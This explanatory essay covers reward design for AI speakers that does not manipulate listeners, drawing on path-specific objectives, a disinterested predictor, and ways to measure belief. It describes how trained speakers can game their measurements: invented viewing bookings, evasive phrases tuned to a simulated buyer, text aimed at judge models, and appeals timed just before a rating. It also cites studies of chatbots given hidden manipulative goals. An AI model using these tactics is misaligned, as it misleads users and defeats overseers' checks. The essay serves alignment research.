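A simpler approach is to separate the agent that talks to people from the agent that learns from their feedback. Raters talk to one version, and the designer uses their ratings to train a new version from the original starting point. If the first version changes how raters think, it gains nothing from the better ratings they give later. Anthropic retrained its model in each round when it built an early assistant to be helpful and harmless, but it did so to get better data on high-scoring answers.

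This removes the incentive to make lasting changes in the people who give feedback, but a misleading answer can still earn itself a good rating. If raters believe a false booking confirmation from the previous agent and approve of it, the new agent's reward will favour false confirmations, just as the frozen model favoured the word "sound".

The designer also has to give feedback in larger batches. An agent can't learn from a user's reaction in the middle of a conversation if the designer may use that reaction only to train the agent's successor.

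Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tried a related method, moving each recommender to a different group of users at every step so that it wouldn't benefit from changes it had made to users' tastes. When Farquhar and colleagues tested this, users' preferences drifted less at first, but the recommenders eventually became more accurate and the drift increased. Each recommender also returned to the same groups periodically, so the method weakened the incentive without removing it.

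A related method is decoupled approval, in which the agent takes one action and receives feedback on a different one. The agent therefore gets no special credit for an action that corrupts the judge. This is harder to arrange when the action is a message, because a rater has to read a message to judge it, and reading it may mislead them.

### Is it safe to leave beliefs to chance?

An agent with no incentive to change beliefs will still change them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore need a further assumption, which they call stability. A state is stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which is easy to take apart by pressing in the right places but survives being fumbled with or even used as a mallet. Political beliefs might be stable in this sense, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in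 many directions.

Stability is easy to disprove with an example but hard to prove. It fails if the content that most interests someone would also radicalise them. A recommender optimised only to show interesting content would then radicalise people, even though changing their views does not increase its reward.

The naive house buyer's beliefs aren't stable either, since even a broker who chooses messages by coin toss leaves that buyer worse off on average. If every message earned a language model the same reward, the model would keep its habits from earlier training rather than send random messages. Those habits might be honest, or they might come from the sales copy in its training text.

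Carroll and colleagues show that an agent can also do harm by serving the preferences a person would have had without it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but doesn't pursue it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would then dislike the life. If the assistant's reward is based on the preferences Derek would have had without it, the policy with the highest reward is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him, even though he would now rate every step at −10. The assistant isn't rewarded for changing his preferences, but the change is a side effect of the action it is rewarded for.

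Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter rule, which requires a person's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the AI system. In most of their examples, the only policy that met this requirement was to do nothing. They also point out that both rules give up the chance to help people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway. This loss is larger for beliefs, since people usually consult an adviser because they want their beliefs to change.

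### Can beliefs be divided?

The recommender experiment worked because the designers could separate preferences from loyalty. A designer of a conversational agent could try to divide beliefs similarly, so that the agent can earn reward by changing some but not others.

Suppose a buyer must know the time of a viewing to attend it, and the designer treats beliefs about the timetable as safe and beliefs about the condition of the house as delicate. The broker then gets more reward by giving the right time, since this leads to sales even with the buyer's belief about the house's condition held fixed, but it gains nothing by lying about the condition.

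Beliefs are connected, which makes it hard to separate the safe ones from the delicate ones. If the broker says that twenty people have booked viewings, the buyer may conclude that the house must be in good condition. If the designer treats the belief about the other viewers as safe, and that belief makes the buyer hurry to buy, the broker has a reason to invent the bookings. The buyer then becomes more confident in the house's condition as a side effect. If the designer treats the belief about the viewers as delicate too, the designer faces the same choice about the next connected belief.

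Holding one belief fixed can also produce a simulated listener whose beliefs don't fit together. To score an honest warning about subsidence, the program would have to simulate a buyer who has heard about the subsidence and still thinks the house is probably sound. No records of real buyers would show how such a person behaves.

Farquhar and colleagues say that deciding what is delicate is ethically complicated, and that working out the causal diagram is difficult in real settings. They add that the method requires observing the delicate state at least partially, which can be hard for psychological states such as beliefs.

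### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Path-specific objectives start from a reward for consequences and remove part of it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a predictor whose training never rewards or penalizes the effects of its answers on the world. The predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, and training moves its estimates toward the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give for a fixed set of data.

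They call this consequence-invariant training. If people later act on an answer, the results can enter a larger dataset for a later training run, but only as facts to be explained. The designer also can't choose between versions of the predictor by how well they did after release. A company that trained ten versions of a house-condition predictor and kept the one that sold the most houses would break this rule, even if none of the versions had trained on sales.

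The predictor learns by fitting the survey records, so it can learn that a house is probably defective even if no one hears its predictions. This avoids the problem in Sahbane and colleagues' second game.

The data must be prepared so that the predictor doesn't just imitate what people say. Most text enters the dataset as a record that someone made a claim, such as "the broker said that the house was sound". "The house was sound" is a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate its probability. It can therefore learn from records of lies without learning to repeat them.

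Forecasts that change what they predict, such as the newspaper's forecast of a bank run, need separate treatment. Bengio and colleagues have the predictor estimate what would follow from publishing each forecast. A separate program then picks one using explicit criteria, such as safety. Of the three honest forecasts in the bank example, it could publish the lowest, which makes a run least likely. Someone still chooses which future to encourage, but people can inspect that choice because it is made through the explicit criteria rather than inside the predictor.

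Bengio and colleagues also give a bound on the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

They group possible predictors by their fit to the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training contains no signal that favours such errors.

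The bound depends on those two arguments, which the paper doesn't test on a trained system. The paper also specifies what data preparation must achieve but doesn't give a complete algorithm for it. The guarantee doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents built on top of the predictor.

A conversational agent would be one of those agents, because something has to decide which predictions to tell the listener and when. If a program rewarded for sales makes that decision, it can pass on the predictions that favour a sale and withhold the rest.

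## Measuring what the listener believes

Accuracy rewards and belief-misalignment penalties both require a number for what the listener believes. The house-sale examples used an assumed number, such as 0.857 after the word "sound". A real designer has to measure it, and any measurement error becomes part of the reward. If a phrase raises the measured belief without raising the actual belief, training will teach the speaker to use it.

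| Instrument | What goes in | What comes out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking people | A conversation with a real person | The person's ratings before and after | Wages and waiting time for every conversation |
| Simulated listener | The conversation so far and a question | A probability, after each message if needed | Extra model calls throughout training |
| Judge model | The transcript and the listener's starting belief | A predicted final belief | One model call per conversation |
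| Fitted model of belief updating | A starting belief and the strength of each piece of evidence | A belief calculated from a formula | Human data for the fitting, then very little |

### Asking people

PUPPET, described in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), is the largest set of belief ratings taken before and after everyday advice conversations. Each of 1,035 people in the US and UK chose a question, such as whether to start investing, then rated a related statement on a slider from 0 to 100. One statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the investments are risky. They rated the statement again after exchanging five to ten messages with GPT-4o, which in most versions of the experiment had a hidden goal, either harmful or benign.

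Ratings moved an average of 15.7 points in either direction, though many people's ratings barely changed. When the hidden goal was harmful, the odds of moving toward the harmful belief were about twice as high.

Participants earned $12 an hour for about 20 minutes, or $4 per conversation. A modest training run of 100 steps with 64 conversations each would therefore cost about $25,600 in wages and take participants more than 2,100 hours. Each step would also have to wait for the conversations to finish.

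A change in rating isn't always caused by the speaker, since people may change their minds just by thinking about a topic. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by giving a third of their 10,101 participants a set of one-sided information cards instead of a conversation. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal and, in one version, instructions to use manipulative tactics. In a task about food supplements, the model without those instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. A reward based on the raw change would have credited the model for influence that the cards could have matched.

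The same study measured actions as well as ratings. In the supplement task, the model with manipulative instructions changed more people's preferences than the cards did. But the researchers found no significant difference in how many people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement, or asked to consult a health adviser. Slider ratings may reflect changes too weak to affect a decision.

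When listeners are asked what they believe also matters. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their belief after every message while GPT-5 argued against the side they leaned toward. The responses fell into two groups. One group of 44 people ended an average of 4 points closer to GPT-5's position, while the other 40 people ended 44 points closer, after a large early shift that partly reversed. A speaker rewarded for the final rating could exploit this kind of reversal by saving its strongest appeal for just before the question. Shen and colleagues also took their second reading immediately, so their results don't show how long the changes lasted.

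Asking more often would catch some of these temporary shifts, but Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions can themselves change people's answers. Paying people for accurate beliefs might encourage careful answers, but this isn't possible for matters of opinion.

People who know they are testing a suspicious speaker may also respond differently from ordinary users. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. About half saw notices that named the chatbot's tactics and likely motives, and their beliefs moved 78% less toward its goal than those of people who saw no notices. A speaker trained with forewarned raters could therefore look harmless and still mislead users who trust it.

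### Why counting tactics is not enough

Counting manipulative tactics in the transcript may be a poor substitute for measuring beliefs, though it would be easier. Shen and colleagues tested four existing methods for detecting manipulation, deception or unethical persuasion. Almost all the scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief change. The exception was a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, which had a correlation of 0.137.

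Poor detection may explain part of this. Smith and colleagues asked a language model to label the tactics in 100 chatbot replies, and its labels matched those of two human annotators barely more often than expected by chance. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

Akbulut and colleagues provide separate evidence from an experiment that varied whether a model was instructed to manipulate people. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had those instructions, compared with 8.8% when it didn't. Yet the instructions made no significant difference to how often the model changed people's beliefs. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes in belief, and disparaging other groups with larger ones. These correlations don't establish causation, since the model may have turned to fear and guilt when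 a person was already resisting.

In Wei and colleagues' simulated trials, by contrast, several misaligned tactics were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The tasks and lists of tactics were different, but simulated jurors may also respond to tactics that don't persuade people. A tactic penalty can still be worthwhile if the designer objects to the tactics themselves, but it doesn't measure how much the speaker has changed anyone's beliefs.

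### A judge that reads the transcript

A judge model estimates the listener's belief directly. Shen and colleagues gave four language models each conversation, the statement and the person's first rating of it, and asked them to predict the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in rating ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the person's age, personality and values didn't consistently help.

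These correlations are much better than those for tactics, but the predictions were still poor for individual people. A judge that always predicted no change would have been wrong by 15.7 points on average. GPT-4o (14.3) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (15.6) did better than that, while Gemini 2.0 Flash (15.9) and Llama-3.1-70B (16.6) did slightly worse.

Averaging reduces random error. If the typical random error is 20 points for one conversation, it is about 0.6 points for an average over 1,000 conversations. So a designer could use a judge to compare two trained speakers, as long as it makes the same systematic errors for both. Training demands more of the judge, because the speaker learns from the scores of individual conversations and can discover what raises them.

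A speaker could get the listener to write "that makes sense" before the conversation ends, and the judge might mistake politeness for belief. The speaker could also write text aimed at the judge, as the mathematics model in Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments did. Subtle influence may be harder to detect. For all four judges, the correlation was lowest when the chatbot had a benign hidden goal and tailored its advice to the person. GPT-4o's correlation was highest, at 0.54, when the goal was harmful and the advice was tailored. However, for three of the four judges, the average error didn't differ significantly between conditions.

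### A simulated listener that reports its belief

In several of the training experiments, a language model played the listener and answered questions about its beliefs. Wei and colleagues' juror and Liu and colleagues' persuadee are two examples.

The listener's ordinary reply is a less reliable measure of its belief, because a model may reject an argument in words and still change its answer. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, therefore asked a separate yes-or-no question after each persuasive message and measured belief by the probability of the first word of the answer. They left the question out of the later conversation so it wouldn't affect what followed. Asking models to state their confidence made them give up correct beliefs sooner.

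The choice of listener model also matters a great deal. Huang and colleagues measured how often a model kept a correct answer despite up to four messages arguing against it. The average was 71.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 3.5% for the small Llama 3.2-3B, which usually gave in at the first message. Larger models weren't always more resistant: Qwen 2.5 scored 49.3% with 7 billion parameters and 32.5% with 72 billion. Training a speaker against the small Llama does little to encourage good arguments, since almost any argument works.

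### How simulated listeners differ from people

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared 391 people in the UK with simulated versions of them. Each person rated three topics on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments on each, and rated the topics again. Six language models received the person's first rating, demographic details and personality scores, and predicted the second rating.

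Five of the six models were about right on average, but their typical error for an individual was between 0.64 and 0.82 points. The simulated listeners' ratings changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts, and tended to include too few extreme values. When the models also had to predict the first rating, all six made systematic errors on the second. Removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. A designer who wants realistic listeners should therefore collect people's actual starting beliefs before adding those details.

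The models ranked the comments by how convincing they were, and their rankings had almost no relation to people's. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) found a similar gap in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, which used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark replies that changed their mind. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't, and asked eight models to judge every reply separately.

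The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their Cohen's kappa scores were between 0.079 and 0.178, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A human judge, who wouldn't know the original poster either, would probably also fall short of perfect agreement. In Pohl and colleagues' study, people often disagreed with each other about which comments were convincing.

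Still, the models differed from people in consistent ways. New content and assertive wording made replies more persuasive to people. Replies that stayed close to the original post were more persuasive to the models, and assertive wording had no clear effect on them. The models gave too much weight to credentials and personal experience, and too little to emotion. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded people 42% of the time and the models 24% of the time, although such replies were rare.

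The same model may overestimate persuasion when it simulates the listener and underestimate it when it judges as an observer. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the original poster, 38% of its judgments wrongly accepted a reply that had failed to persuade the poster, and 8% wrongly rejected one that had succeeded. When it predicted the poster's reaction as an observer, 9% of its judgments were wrong acceptances and 38% were wrong rejections. All eight models became more resistant as observers.

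Using several models as listeners may not help, because the models agreed with each other considerably more than with people. This agreement also weakens some of the evidence that trained speakers generalise. The speakers in Liu and colleagues' study and in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* also worked on unfamiliar listeners, but those were language models too.

### Formulas for how people update

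Instead of trusting a language model to behave like a person, a designer can specify how the listener should update. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, take several formulas from psychology and economics. One is Grether's model, which adds two exponents to Bayes' rule. With two possible states, it is

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

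The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the message is in one state than in the other. If α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. A person gives too little weight to the prior if α is below 1, and too little to the evidence if β is below 1.

In the house sale, the prior odds of a sound house are 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and the word "sound" has a likelihood ratio of 9. A Bayesian buyer reaches odds of 6, or a belief of 0.857. A buyer with β = 0.5 multiplies the prior odds by 3 and reaches odds of 2, or a belief of 0.667.

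Another formula, affine distortion, mixes the Bayesian answer with a reference belief such as the prior:

new belief = χ × prior + (1 − χ) × Bayesian belief

With χ at about 0.42, this also gives 0.667 after "sound". The two formulas differ only slightly after "defective", at 0.182 and 0.207. The designer can't tell them apart from one reading, and so needs several readings from each person or has to assume that similar people update alike.

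Large language models could roughly follow these formulas when Cheng and colleagues described them in a prompt, but small ones couldn't. The researchers then trained three small models with a reward of 1 minus the distance between the model's stated belief and the formula's answer. The models' average error fell by 26.5% on formulas with more extreme settings than those in training.

To compare the method with real decisions, the researchers fitted Grether's model to verdicts from 446 sessions of the Old Bailey. Stronger language models matched the real verdicts better when given the fitted values of α and β than when given a description of the judge's persona, by roughly 4.7% to 9.1%. This supports the formula as a description of verdicts, although a verdict shows only whether the belief was above or below a threshold.

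Moore and colleagues built a more detailed listener for 27 debate topics. For each topic, a small network links the main belief to three or four related beliefs. A language model splits each message into separate claims and estimates their direction and strength. The network then updates its probabilities, and the language model writes a reply.

The researchers then tested whether listeners would be persuaded by a speaker that just repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". An ordinary simulated listener changed its beliefs more in response to these bare assertions than to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, its belief that governments should be allowed to censor the internet rose from 0.03 to 0.92 after bare assertions, but hardly changed after GPT-5's arguments. The network listener changed its beliefs less in response to assertions than to arguments. When the researchers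 ranked six speakers, the one making bare assertions came second with the ordinary listener and last with the network listener.

The network's advantage over the ordinary listener was much smaller for reproducing the final beliefs of particular people, with an average error of 0.143 compared with 0.145. A language model also rated the network's conversations about as humanlike as real ones, but the model may share the biases of the listeners it was rating.

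A trained speaker can exploit a formula for the listener's belief through its inputs. These include the strength of each claim, which another language model usually judges in free conversation. If the program treats every claim as new evidence, a broker who says "sound" a second time raises the Bayesian buyer's belief from 0.857 to 0.982. A real buyer would recognise the repetition.

Training against more realistic listeners can also make speakers more effective manipulators. Cheng and colleagues found that speakers trained against listeners with a mixture of updating rules changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than speakers trained against Bayesian listeners alone.

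### Training against a listener that over-trusts confidence

In an invented example, a survey leaves the broker 70% sure that a house is sound, and the broker can choose between three phrases. The simulated buyer trusts confident wording too much, so each phrase raises its belief more than it would raise a real person's. The simulated buyer and the real person both start with a belief of 0.4 that the house is sound. The belief-change reward is the rise in the simulated buyer's belief, and the accuracy reward is the average logarithmic score.

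| The broker says the house is | Simulated buyer's belief | Real buyer's belief | Belief-change reward | Accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "possibly sound" | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.66 |
| "probably sound" | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.76 |
| "certainly sound" | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.59 | −1.39 |

With the belief-change reward, the broker learns to say "certainly" regardless of the survey's results. Real buyers end up with a confidence of 0.85, which is higher than the evidence supports.

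The accuracy reward has the opposite effect. "Possibly" scores highest because it brings the simulated buyer's belief closest to 70%. But real buyers who hear "possibly" end up at 50%, whereas "probably" would have left them at 70%. The scoring rule is proper, and the broker has learned to inform the simulated buyer honestly, but real buyers understand the words differently.

A listener that trusts some wording too little causes another problem. Suppose the house is defective, and the designer combines a point per sale with a belief-misalignment penalty of weight 1.5, enough to stop plain lies to a doubtful buyer. The broker discovers that "no surveyor has complained to me" moves the simulated buyer only from 0.4 to 0.5, which is just enough for a sale, but moves real buyers to 0.857. In training, the broker earns

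plain lie: 1 − 1.5 × 0.457 ≈ 0.31

honest report: 1.5 × 0.331 ≈ 0.50

evasive phrase: 1 − 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.85

The broker learns the evasive phrase, and the measured penalty stays low while real buyers are as badly misled as by the lie.

A designer can't assume which way a listener will err. Moore and colleagues' ordinary listener was swayed by bare assertions, while Chen and colleagues' models were less sensitive to assertive wording than people were. People can also trust confidence too much, as *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports. A listener's prior knowledge can also distort the measurement. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained speakers on how confident they sounded to a simulated listener. They told the listener to ignore what it already knew, but it struggled to do so, and they had to hide the answers so that its ratings wouldn't partly reflect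 its own knowledge.

One remedy is to ask a sample of people what probability each phrase conveys to them, then adjust the simulated listener to match. Another is to have the speaker state percentages. But *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's stated confidence may be learned rhetoric, and that users may trust a precise number too much.

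### What would carry over to training with people

A speaker has an incentive to exploit measurement errors whoever the listener is. If it trains on people's ratings, it would learn to do whatever raises them, including producing short-lived enthusiasm. The weak link between tactics and belief change should also hold for human listeners, since it was found in conversations with real people, although training could produce tactics that work better.

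It is less clear how well particular speakers trained on simulated listeners would do with people. El and Zou's sales pitches won about as often with people as with the simulated audience, which suggests that some persuasive skill transfers. The differences in how people and models respond to evidence suggest that other habits won't. Moore and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether speakers that do well with simulated listeners also persuade people.

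None of the human studies in this section trained a speaker on the beliefs people reported, so they don't show whether such training would produce honest explanations, flattery or something else. The bare assertions given to the network listener followed a fixed script, so we also don't know whether it would stay hard to fool if a speaker trained against it. A penalty that reduces belief misalignment in simulated listeners might not leave people better informed.

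Testing a finished speaker with people is much cheaper than training it with them. If individual belief changes vary as much as in PUPPET, with a standard deviation of about 22 points, a test with 300 people per speaker would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two speakers. At $4 per person, the 600 people would cost $2,400. The designer should use new questions and a later follow-up, and should avoid testing dozens of versions and keeping the one with the best result. Doing so would turn the test into another reward and favour speakers that exploit its errors.
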